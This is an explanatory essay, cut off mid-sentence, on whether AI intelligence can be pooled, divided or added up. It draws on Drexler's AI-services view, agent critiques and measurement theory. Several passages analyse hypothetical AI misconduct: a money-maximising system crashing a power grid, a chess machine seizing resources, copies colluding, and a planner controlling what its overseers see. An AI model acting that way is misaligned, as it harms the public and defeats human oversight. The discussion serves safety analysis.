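# Intelligence as a resource: whether it can be pooled or divided, and how to measure the strength of AI systems

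## What does it mean to call intelligence a resource?

To call intelligence a resource is to treat problem-solving as something people can buy, share out and run short of, like electricity or skilled labour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this view in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, where he called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Until recently, that brain power came only from people, each of whom took about twenty years to educate. An AI system is software, so its owner can run thousands of copies at once, stop them, and give them different jobs the next day. In March 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*.

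The comparison with electricity leaves open how many copies of an AI system are being measured and how long they run, which matters a good deal for the result. Someone who claims that an AI system can do a mathematician's work may mean one copy answering once, one copy computing for a week, or ten thousand copies working together. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

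### Models, tokens and budgets

A *model* is a network of simple mathematical units that developers have trained on data, which for a language model is mostly text. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in current systems) that determine its output for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model amounts to a large file that its owner can copy and run many times. Each running copy is an *instance*.

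Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the number of tokens is a measure of how much work a model does. *Inference* means running a finished model, and the *inference budget* is how much computing developers allow while the system works on a task, measured in tokens, money or time. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, if the model writes a computer program, the harness can run it, feed the error message back and let the model try again. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Testers use benchmarks to estimate a system's *capability*, meaning what it can reliably do on stated tasks under stated conditions.

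### Three uses of one word

In its most familiar use, "intelligence" means a property of a person or a system. The engineer Eric Drexler points out in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that even this use covers two properties. People call children intelligent for how they learn and adults for what they can do. The two go together in a healthy human, but AI developers usually separate them by training a model first and then deploying it with its weights fixed. A deployed model can therefore be very capable without gaining any lasting skill from its work, although it may still pick up a pattern from the text it is given.

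The word can also name an individual, as when a film has "an alien intelligence" or a newspaper writes about what "the AI" will do. Individuals are harder to count among programs than among people. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow that a single superintelligence (a system far more capable than humans in virtually every field) might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. They set their threshold for superintelligence at beating large groups of human experts, partly to avoid saying where an individual ends and a collective begins. Which humans to compare machines with is just as unsettled. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that Bostrom would measure machines against the combined intellectual capability of humanity as well as against single people, and argues that the choice also affects what developers try to build.

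*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, argues that he counts people, governments, emulated brains and computers as intelligent systems but never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. This objection is serious if we want to say how much more intelligent a government is than a computer, but it matters less if we only want to know which of two systems solves more of the same hundred problems.

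Altman's meter belongs to a third use, in which intelligence is a supply of problem-solving work. Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence this way when they expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with standard grades and interchangeable suppliers. Drexler goes further in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He argues that AI is best understood as a supply of capability for people to combine and direct, a position we can call the resource view.

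These uses are easy to confuse. Drexler calls intelligence a capacity, a property and a resource in a single sentence of *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. Unlike a property, a resource can run out. Suppose a law firm runs one model on 500 contracts overnight, using 500 instances. The property stays the same because the model's weights don't change. The number of individuals is one or 500, depending on how one counts. The supply is 500 contracts' worth of checking, all of which the firm paid for.

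### The stock and the flow

Economists distinguish a stock, which exists at a moment, from a flow, which people use up over a period. The trained weights are the stock. They can be copied exactly, and copying them takes nothing away from the original. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator can also duplicate a system's memory state, so that the copy keeps the original's experience as well as its way of working. Bostrom made a similar point in a short essay on Edge: a new copy begins with all the knowledge its predecessors gathered, whereas every human starts from the beginning. Economists call a good of this kind non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A company can still keep its weights secret and charge for access, but the resulting shortage comes from that restriction and would end if the company published the weights.

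The flow is the computing that a system uses on a task. A copied file does nothing until it runs on chips, and every token it reads or writes takes chip time and electricity. Chip time is scarce in the ordinary sense, because an hour used on a proof can't also be used on a contract. At the same conference, Altman argued that if OpenAI builds too little computing capacity, it either cannot sell the service or must sell it at a very high price, which would leave access to the rich or force governments to ration it, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială va deveni o utilitate, ca apa și curentul electric*. He has an interest in saying so, since his company needs investors to pay for data centres, but chip time is scarce regardless.

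Computing may remain scarce even if the price of a given answer falls close to nothing. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall about fourfold each year if the trends in hardware and software continue. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. But they say total spending might not shrink, because more advanced models may need far more computing per task, and in a contest such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders are both likely to use more AI as it gets cheaper. Altman made a similar prediction about ordinary demand in an interview at Stanford, which 李 summarised in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*. He compared AI with energy, which people use more of when the price drops, and said demand would probably keep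 outpacing new hardware.

Flow can also turn into stock. Training uses an enormous amount of computing and produces weights that remain afterwards. Genewein and colleagues note that once a system has computed solutions, developers can store them in the weights of later models, if those models are large enough and there is enough data. A later model may then solve in seconds a problem that first took a month of searching.

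The comparison with electricity fails because tokens aren't interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are. A million tokens from a weak model and a million from a strong one may differ completely in what they accomplish. Token counts measure the flow of computing, but we can't use them to determine whether problem-solving itself comes in amounts that add up, as mass does.

### Pooling and division

The two basic ways to use a supply of intelligence are pooling and division. *Pooling* combines the work of several systems, or several runs of one system, on the same task. *Division* splits one task among workers, or shares one supply of computing among several tasks.

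Suppose a mathematician has ten copies of a model, each with enough computing for one serious attempt at a proof. She can pool them by setting all ten to prove the same theorem and keeping any proof that works, or divide them by giving each copy a different theorem. Which works better for her depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed. The calculation below assumes that the ten theorems are equally hard and that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

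| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Ten copies on one theorem: chance of a proof | Ten copies on ten theorems: average number of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 10% | about 65% | 1 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

The middle figure in the second column comes from the chance that all ten attempts fail, which is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. On these assumptions, pooling never yields more proofs than division. It does raise the chance of proving one particular theorem, which is useful when that theorem matters much more than the other nine, but most of the extra attempts are wasted if the theorem is easy.

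The assumptions make pooling look somewhat better than it is. Copies with identical weights tend to make the same mistakes, so ten attempts may be worth fewer than ten independent ones. Pooling also requires a *verifier*, a person or program that can recognise the correct proof among the failures, and not every task has a good one. The copies here work in isolation, though, and copies that read one another's drafts might do better or worse than the table suggests. The mathematician could also cut the theorem into ten smaller steps and hand them out. This is division too, since it splits a task among workers, and it depends on whether the steps can be proved separately.

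### What copying supplies

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates three ways in which a mind could surpass the human one, and the distinction helps to show what ten copies of a mind, or ten million, would add. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking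 better ones. The guide leaves open whether collective intelligence is a separate kind of improvement or only a means to the other two.

According to the guide, Bostrom holds that a collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and that it does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Copying a model directly adds only members, but it may also make them easier to organise, since the copies can have the same goals and, in some designs, share memories.

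Copying an AI system does not increase its speed in Bostrom's sense. Ten copies produce ten times as many tokens per hour, but no single chain of reasoning finishes sooner. The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction between *depth*, meaning faster sequential computation, and *breadth*, meaning more computation in parallel. Copying adds breadth, but increasing depth requires faster chips or more efficient software.

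Copying also does not improve quality, at least not directly. Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that running more instances of a system does not change the intelligence of the individual model. They add that the instances could staff large organisations of digital workers, which might be collectively much more intelligent than any member. In the guide's summary of Bostrom, the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A large enough collective of copied researchers might therefore design a better model. The gain in quality would then come from what the collective discovered, and copying does not guarantee a discovery.

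### How much work, and how hard a problem

The distinction in the bottom row of the table is the most important one for measuring AI. If a single attempt at a theorem has no chance of success, ten thousand attempts of the same kind have none either. More copies of a system can do more work, but they can solve harder problems only if they can do something together that none of them could do alone.

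Solving a hard problem takes more in practice than working through many easy steps, even though a clerk with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computer program. There can be too many steps to carry out, and somebody has to find the program first. Genewein and colleagues observe that just giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain that is not a toy, including chess. The large gains came from better ways to search, such as rules of thumb that discard most possibilities without examining them.

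When scientists make fewer advances per person, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are poorly organised or their problems have become harder. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose, at a guess, by about the same factor. By his figures, total output stayed flat, and he blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot read or act on most of what their colleagues find. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, answered that the problems had become harder. Many laboratories could have done the field's first experiments, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking layers of material with extreme precision. The first commenter did not show his data, so his figures deserve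 little weight. But flat output would fit both explanations equally well, and the same would be true if the researchers were AI systems. To separate the explanations, a test has to hold the difficulty of the problems fixed and count how many get solved, or hold the budget fixed and make the problems harder until the system fails.

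## Should AI be seen as a pool of capability or as a set of agents?

Writers on superintelligence have usually pictured it as an *agent*, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or designing a new AI system. Drexler used the term *comprehensive AI services* for a collection that could perform practically any task, including building any service it lacked. Such a collection would have the range expected of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but no single system within it would need that range.

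This argument underlies the resource view, and it contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people can assemble general capability from parts, and the second is that a capable system need not have goals of its own. The case for the first claim is considerably stronger.

### Learning and doing

Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so the model can work without learning. Drexler compares this to a human expert who has lost the ability to form long-term memories, perhaps because of a drug. She might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent.

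Learning can also happen without an individual learner. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that send their records to one training centre. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. Ten thousand cars collect 10,000 hours of driving in an hour, more than a year of nonstop driving. If engineers correct each new kind of mistake promptly, a given car has at most about a 1/N chance of encountering it. Every car downloads the same improved software, so it makes little sense to ask which car learned to drive better.

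Drexler accepts that developers can combine learning and action in one system. In *The Resource Frame* he also expects lasting memory and accumulated skills to become more valuable as AI takes on more complex tasks. He argues that a system, like the fleet, can carry knowledge from one task to the next without having a self it tries to preserve. That seems right, but a system that remembers last month's work is easier to treat as an individual than a frozen model is, so this part of the argument weakens as systems gain memory.

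### Covering the space of tasks

Models are easy to recombine. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler points out that engineers can combine a vision model with different vehicle controllers and language models, and can update each one separately. But a collection of narrow services is only useful if each task is sent to a service that can do it. Drexler suggests picturing every task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor, and a more general service covers a larger region.

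The picture also has a mathematical form. A network can turn each task and each service into a *vector*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The closeness of a task vector t to a service vector s is then the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

Here t · s means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |t| and |s| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most pairs of random vectors with this many numbers. A request to label the trees in an aerial photograph should score high with services that label objects in images and low with services that translate contracts. The system sends the request to the services with the highest scores. Drexler notes that one search method could return 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and that the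 online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers.

If no service is close enough, a development service trains a new one, which takes data, computing and some time. If that fails too, a slower and more expensive AI research service can search for a new design. Drexler concludes that such a collection would be generally intelligent because it could extend itself to new tasks, even though no single component could do every task.

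Alibaba's system shows that this kind of lookup works on a very large scale, but recommending a product is easier than assembling services for a job whose parts depend on one another. A heavier aircraft engine, for example, may require a different wing, and the new wing may change which engine is best. Drexler shows how general capability could exist without a general component, but we can't tell from the lookup method whether the assembled system would do large jobs well.

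Drexler's better evidence is that people already work this way. No one person masters organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but a chemical company can employ a specialist in each. He also cites a translation network from 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts", chosen from thousands of small networks. The small networks had identical designs but came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training. The example supports division of labour, but it isn't evidence for separate services, because the developers trained the experts together as parts of one system.

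### Capability without goals

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler uses the name *creature frame* for the expectation that an intelligent system will behave like an animal: protect itself, compete for resources and resist control. His alternative is the resource view, which he calls the *resource frame*. He traces the creature frame to evolution, which selects whole organisms. Those that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so every mental ability in animals evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on tasks, without scoring the model on its own survival. Drexler therefore expects *responsive agency* by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

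Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition and self-preservation, and they can reproduce both when the context prompts them. Some kinds of training can also produce goal-directed behaviour, and so can a design that keeps a goal active over time. Drexler calls this *contingent* agency because it depends on conditions that developers could change. This makes his claim easier to defend but less reassuring, since almost every large language model learns from human writing.

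Even a system with a goal can have a small one. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. Drexler infers that a superintelligent system could have the sole goal of translating one sentence. But a small goal can still justify using enormous resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. To prevent this, Drexler proposes limiting the time and resources for a task as well as its aim. A chess program limited to three minutes and one computer would not benefit from a second computer that would take a year to build.

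The claims about structure and motives can come apart in either direction, as these examples show.

| | No lasting goal | A lasting, open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| One integrated system | A network that translates a sentence and stops | A single agent that plans for years to gain resources |
| Many combined services | AI tools that draft designs for human engineers | A program that uses other AI services to make as much money as it can |

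The money-making program comes from Drexler's own report. He imagines a system with access to the internet and other AI services that its owners have trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. This system could fit everything he says about structure, including that its owners could replace any of the services it uses, and still have a dangerous goal.

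Drexler argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. To establish that high capability must produce dangerous agency, they have to show it for every capable system, whereas he needs only one workable design that avoids it. This is a fair reply to the claim that dangerous agency is inevitable. But a government writing rules for AI companies needs to know what they are likely to build, because a safe design does little good if nobody chooses it.

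### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team also reject the idea of one giant artificial mind, but they expect billions of interacting agents where Drexler expects a pool of services. They hold that intelligence comes from the interaction of different perspectives and isn't a single quantity that must be above or below the human level. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

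Their evidence from AI is a study that two of them co-wrote on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often read like a discussion in which several voices questioned and checked one another. When the researchers prompted and amplified this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved, and they conclude that the style causes the models' advantage. In related work, base models also became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers.

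These results suggest that disagreement helps reasoning, but they don't show that several systems reason better than one. A single network generated every voice in the discussion, so "society" here describes how the text is organised. Testing whether separate models gain anything by talking to one another requires experiments on multi-agent systems.

The relational and resource views disagree about whether capability belongs to the parts. For Drexler, a good translation service remains good wherever its operator uses it. If Evans and colleagues are right, part of what the scribe could do belonged to the office where he worked, and a test of the scribe alone would miss it. Both views can be right about different tasks, since translating a sentence depends little on colleagues, while running a grain supply depends on them almost entirely.

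In practice the two proposals are similar. Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents modelled on a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Drexler wants some AI systems to propose competing plans, people to choose among them, other systems to carry out limited tasks, and still others to monitor the results. Evans and colleagues also expect an agent with a complex task to copy itself, hand out subtasks to the copies and combine their results, which would make the agent itself a pool of workers.

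### Where agents and services overlap

A hospital's nurses are a resource to the manager who plans the rota and individuals to anyone who works with them. If AI can also be both, critics may ask what Drexler rules out by calling intelligence a resource and not an entity. The AI services he describes include agents, which he regards as one kind of product among many, and he concedes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents.

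Formal definitions don't clearly separate agents from services either. In decision theory, an agent is rational if its choices are consistent enough to maximise the expected value of some *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Drexler points out that a program that does nothing passes this test, as does a program that acts only once, since neither can make inconsistent choices. The word "service" is just as loose. Drexler defines a comprehensive collection of services so broadly that it includes anything an AGI could do. Services can therefore match an AGI by definition, but we still have to find out whether they can do so at a similar cost and quality.

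Drexler draws the contrast more practically. Someone who uses a collection of systems can ask one to criticise another's plan, or test and replace one while leaving the rest alone. None of this is possible with a single agent. An engineer can check these differences, so the structural claim isn't merely verbal. But the objection does show that we learn very little about a system's behaviour by calling it a resource. To predict its behaviour, we need to know whether it keeps a goal between tasks and whether it acts without a request.

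### Would a single agent do better?

Even if services can do everything an agent can, an integrated agent might do it better or more cheaply. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says in his summary, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the report's core idea is to study how people will develop general intelligence, without assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. The report is therefore partly a forecast, which events can support or undermine.

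Later developments count against one part of Drexler's 2019 report. He wrote that it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing moves in the board game Go, identifying faces and translating English into French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later, argues that he neglected *foundation models*, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs, and that his report left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Today one language model can translate a contract, write software and explain organic chemistry, which is close to the generality that Drexler doubted.

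The services model can accommodate foundation models, because each is a service that covers a very wide range of tasks. Drexler later included large language models in his discussion in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, and still located general intelligence in flexible combinations of services. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* quotes researchers at Berkeley, who observed in February 2024 that systems with several components increasingly produced the best results. The observation supports his view less than it seems to, because such a system may consist of one general model and some ordinary software tools.

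Foundation models are a bigger problem for Drexler's argument about safety. He wants diverse systems to check one another, and he lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion easier. Copies of one foundation model share the same training, so one copy is a weaker check on another's plan than an independent system would be. A large pool is not necessarily diverse, though an operator can still use models from several companies.

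A second reason to expect agents is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that an AI that acts for itself will outperform one that only advises people, because it doesn't have to wait for human approval and can learn more efficiently by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. Drexler accepts part of this, and expects people to hand over "tactical" decisions where speed is critical, such as steering a vehicle. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options to a person. His argument is persuasive for a company's ten-year plan, which can wait a day for the board, but less so when a rival's systems are acting every minute and waiting for each approval means falling behind.

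Drexler also claimed that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. This is true for a client who wants a bridge designed, but not for one who wants to get rich without supervising anything, because that client wants the open-ended agent itself. Drexler wrote in the report that it is possible or even likely that people will build money-maximising agents. In his essay four years later, he accepted that dangerous agents might still arise in a world of AI services, "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

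There are good reasons to expect that people will build highly capable agents, and Drexler's forecast of weak demand for them looks mistaken. But this doesn't mean that general capability requires an agent. A foundation model that answers questions and then stops is general and integrated but has no lasting goal of its own.

### When a pool acts as one agent

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agrees that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single superhuman AI exists. But he argues that Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge on something like a single goal-directed agent. He thinks the services model may describe the first stage of AI development well but be less accurate for the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

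Drexler gives several reasons to doubt that convergence is automatic. Decision theory has no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, so a group of rational agents need not maximise anything. He compares the tendencies of a large collection of services to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light. The world economy acquires resources and improves its technology, but nobody concludes that it has a will. He also thinks designers can prevent collusion by using many diverse systems in opposed roles and ensuring that a plot fails unless every participant joins it.

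One of his arguments about collusion no longer holds for modern language models. He says that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another agent's purpose. That is true of a program that turns one sentence into another and keeps no record of earlier exchanges. A modern language model also has fixed weights, but its output depends on the text it has just read, so two copies that exchange messages can reach an agreement and act on it.

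The world economy is also a convenient comparison for Drexler because nobody directs it. A company is a harder case. Its employees have limited tasks and go home in the evening, but the company pursues profit for decades. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. Drexler similarly concedes in his report that human organisations using AI services would naturally seek resources and power, even if the services did not.

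Suppose a company gives an AI planning service the standing goal of raising market share. The planner can commission research, advertising and legal advice from other AI services, and the company renews the planner's budget each quarter if sales have gone up. Each commissioned service finishes its assignment and stops, as Drexler recommends. The goal remains because it is in the standing instruction, the stored plans and the rule for renewing the budget, so the company could replace every model in the system without changing what the system pursues. Drexler's main evidence that there is no single entity is that the parts are easy to replace, but this also helps the goal outlast them.

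A pool can therefore act as one agent even when no component has a lasting goal, but it need not. The same models, rented to a thousand clients with conflicting aims, would have no common goal. In the market-share example, Drexler's safeguards still work if the company's managers can question the legal service directly or ask a rival system to criticise the plan. But if the planning service controls every message that reaches the managers, they are in practice dealing with a single agent, however many models it contains.

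## Can intelligence be added up like mass or money?

If AI is a supply of problem-solving, we can ask how large the supply is and whether two suppliers have twice as much as one. Mass and money add up simply. Two one-kilogram bags of rice weigh two kilograms, and two people with $100 each have $200 between them. The things people use to solve problems, such as computing and hours of work, add up in the same way. The ability to solve problems generally does not, and the theory of measurement helps to explain why.

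### What an additive quantity requires

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent facts about objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science*, its most influential mathematical version is the representational theory, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in a 1971 treatise. To add amounts of something, we need a way to compare two objects and a way to combine them. A balance does both for mass. We compare two objects by putting one in each pan, and combine them by putting both in the same pan. If the comparisons follow certain rules, we can give every object a number m so that heavier objects have larger numbers and

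m(a and b together) = m(a) + m(b)

An *extensive quantity* is one that adds in this way. The rules are facts about the objects, so we can check them before assigning any numbers. For example, if one stone outweighs another, it must still do so after we add identical bricks to both pans. Enough grains of rice must also outweigh any anvil.

Luce and Suppes remark in *Representational Measurement Theory* that numbers seem a natural fit wherever people have a clear sense of "greater than". Most people have such a sense for intelligence, but it only lets us compare, and to add intelligence up we also need a way to combine it.

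Some quantities, such as temperature, don't add up when we combine things. If we pour a litre of water at 30°C into another litre at 30°C, the mass doubles but the temperature stays the same, which makes temperature an *intensive quantity*. Other quantities add only when we combine things in a certain way. Two 10-ohm resistors have a total resistance of 20 ohms if we connect them end to end, but only 5 ohms if we connect them side by side. So we can't say whether intelligence adds until we say how the intelligent systems are working together.

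Addition also depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual classification in 1946, which includes these three types.

| Scale | Example | What the numbers tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Which mineral is harder, but not by how much |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | How large a difference is, but not how many times hotter one thing is than another |
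| Ratio | Kilograms, metres, kelvins | Differences and also ratios, because zero means none |

An interval scale, such as Celsius, has an arbitrary zero point, so sums on it are meaningless. If we add 30°C to 30°C, we get 60°C. In Fahrenheit, both temperatures are 86°F, and they add up to 172°F, or about 78°C. The sum depends on which scale we use, so it can't be a property of what we measured.

### Two people with an IQ of 100

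Publishers of IQ tests set the average score in a reference population to 100 and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, to 15. A person who scores 115 does better than about 84% of that population. A score of 200 would be almost seven standard deviations above average, and if scores followed a normal curve that far out, only about one person in 76 billion would reach it.

The publishers could subtract 100 from every score without losing any information. Two average people would then score 0 each, and their scores would add up to 0, which is average. On the usual scale, their scores add up to 200, which is higher than anyone alive is likely to score. As with the thermometers, the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

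A better scale wouldn't solve the problem, because people's knowledge overlaps. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take a test of ten questions, and a team gets credit for any question that at least one member can answer. Ann can answer questions 1 to 6, Ben 6 to 10, and Cara 1 to 5. Ann outscores Ben 6 to 5, but Ann and Cara score 6 as a team, while Ben and Cara score 10. So we can't give each person a number that matches their individual ranking and also adds up to the correct ranking of the teams. With mass we can, because if one stone is heavier than another, adding the same brick to both pans of a balance doesn't change which side is heavier.

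If two copies of an AI model always give the same answers, the pair solves exactly what one copy solves. An additive measure would therefore have to give each copy a score x such that x + x = x, which is true only when x is zero.

The philosopher Jacob Nebel runs into a similar difficulty in *The Sum of Well-Being*. He considers several ways to combine lives, such as one after another or side by side, and finds that each requires highly controversial assumptions about what is good. With intelligence, we can at least observe what a team does.

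### Is ability a quantity at all?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, makes the more basic objection that psychologists have never established that abilities are quantities. Michell (1997) takes his definition of a quantity from the mathematician Otto Hölder, who published seven axioms for continuous quantities in 1901. If an attribute satisfies them, its amounts stand in ratios to one another, as when one table is 1.5 times as long as another. Michell argues that scientists must find out whether an attribute has this structure before they can build instruments to measure it. A ranking isn't enough to show this, because we may be able to rank people by ability even if the gaps between them have no definite size.

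In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell calls this failure a pathology of science, meaning that researchers have accepted a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and have ignored the omission. He also says that an unusual definition of measurement has helped psychometricians, psychologists who study mental tests, avoid the question. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects "according to rules", and by that standard any consistent scoring system measures something.

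One reply appeals to a model developed by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In the *Rasch model*, each person has an ability and each test question, or *item*, has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 95% if it is three units higher. Test results can contradict this model. For instance, it implies that if Ann is more likely than Ben to solve one item, she is more likely to solve every item. Ann and Ben's results in the example above would contradict this.

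The Rasch model is closely related to *conjoint measurement*, a method that Luce and Tukey published in 1964 for attributes that we can't combine directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. We can construct additive scales for temperature and pressure by observing how volume changes as both vary, even if we don't already have a way to measure volume. For a mental test, the two attributes are a person's ability and an item's easiness, and their joint effect is the chance of success.

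We can test whether ability and easiness are additive. Suppose Dan does at least as well on item 2 as Eve does on item 1, and Eve does at least as well on item 3 as Finn does on item 2. If success depends on ability plus easiness, Dan must do at least as well on item 3 as Finn does on item 1, because Eve and item 2 cancel out when we add the two inequalities. If people repeatedly violated this pattern by more than chance could explain, ability and easiness would not be additive.

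Defenders of the Rasch model say that they test the quantity hypothesis, together with other assumptions, whenever they check the model against data, and that no science tests a hypothesis in isolation. Hood (2013) also rejects Michell's charge, arguing that psychometricians don't ignore evidence when they choose between rival models or estimate abilities.

Michell was not persuaded, and concluded in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that work with modern item response models, including Rasch's, had still not seriously tested the hypothesis. In his review of Michell, Cosma Shalizi writes that to run a conjoint test of general ability, researchers would have to tell uniform tests from mixed ones, identify people's general and specific abilities without using test scores, and control other causes well enough that errors don't hide the pattern.

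Data can refute a Rasch model, as its defenders say. But a good fit is weak evidence that ability comes in equal units, because we can stretch the ability scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and predict exactly the same answers. We don't need to settle this dispute to decide whether intelligence can be pooled like mass. Even if the defenders are right, they have shown only that a person's ability adds to an item's easiness, which doesn't show that one person's ability adds to another's.

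### Pooling two solvers

We can use the Rasch model to find out what happens when two solvers work together. Suppose both have an ability of 0, they succeed or fail independently, and a perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. The pair fails only when both solvers fail, so if each has a chance p of success, the pair's chance is 1 − (1 − p)². The last column below shows the ability a single solver would need to match the pair.

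| Difficulty of the item | One solver | The pair | Ability of a single solver who matches the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (hard) | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| −3 (easy) | 95.3% | 99.8% | 3.09 |

If ability were additive, the last column would have the same number in every row. Instead, the pair looks slightly better than one member on hard items and much better on easy ones. A single solver with an ability of 3.09 would solve the hard item about 52% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the pair.

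The general formula for the last column is ln(2 + exp(−difficulty)). It approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, as items get harder, and grows without limit as they get easier. No single ability describes the pair, so we can't add abilities on this scale without specifying which items the pair will face.

This result depends on the shape of the Rasch curve, and addition does work for some other curves. Suppose each solver searches for answers at some rate r, and the chance of solving an item of difficulty d is 1 − exp(−r/d), where d is positive. Two independent solvers with rates r₁ and r₂ both fail with probability exp(−(r₁ + r₂)/d). One solver with rate r₁ + r₂ has the same failure probability on every item. In this model, a strong solver differs from a weak one only in speed, so enough weak solvers can replace a strong one on any task.

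So we can't rule out addition on mathematical grounds alone. But anyone who wants to add up the abilities of AI copies has to show that better models behave like faster versions of worse ones, and that the copies fail independently.

### Counting what goes in

Tokens, computing and hours of work are much easier to add. Two runs that each use a million tokens use two million in total, whether or not the two models fail on the same problems. Two lawyers who each work eight hours work 16 hours in total, and if each charges $200 an hour, the client owes $3,200. All of these quantities are extensive and measured on ratio scales.

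Computing and tokens are also resources that a system uses up. In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested quantifying an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should regard lines of code as "lines spent" and not as "lines produced". The same objection applies to tokens. If an engineer improves a program so that it finds the same answers with half the computing, measuring its intelligence by the computing it uses would cut its score in half.

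### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky proposed measuring results instead. To find how much *optimization* an outcome represents, we rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best and calculate

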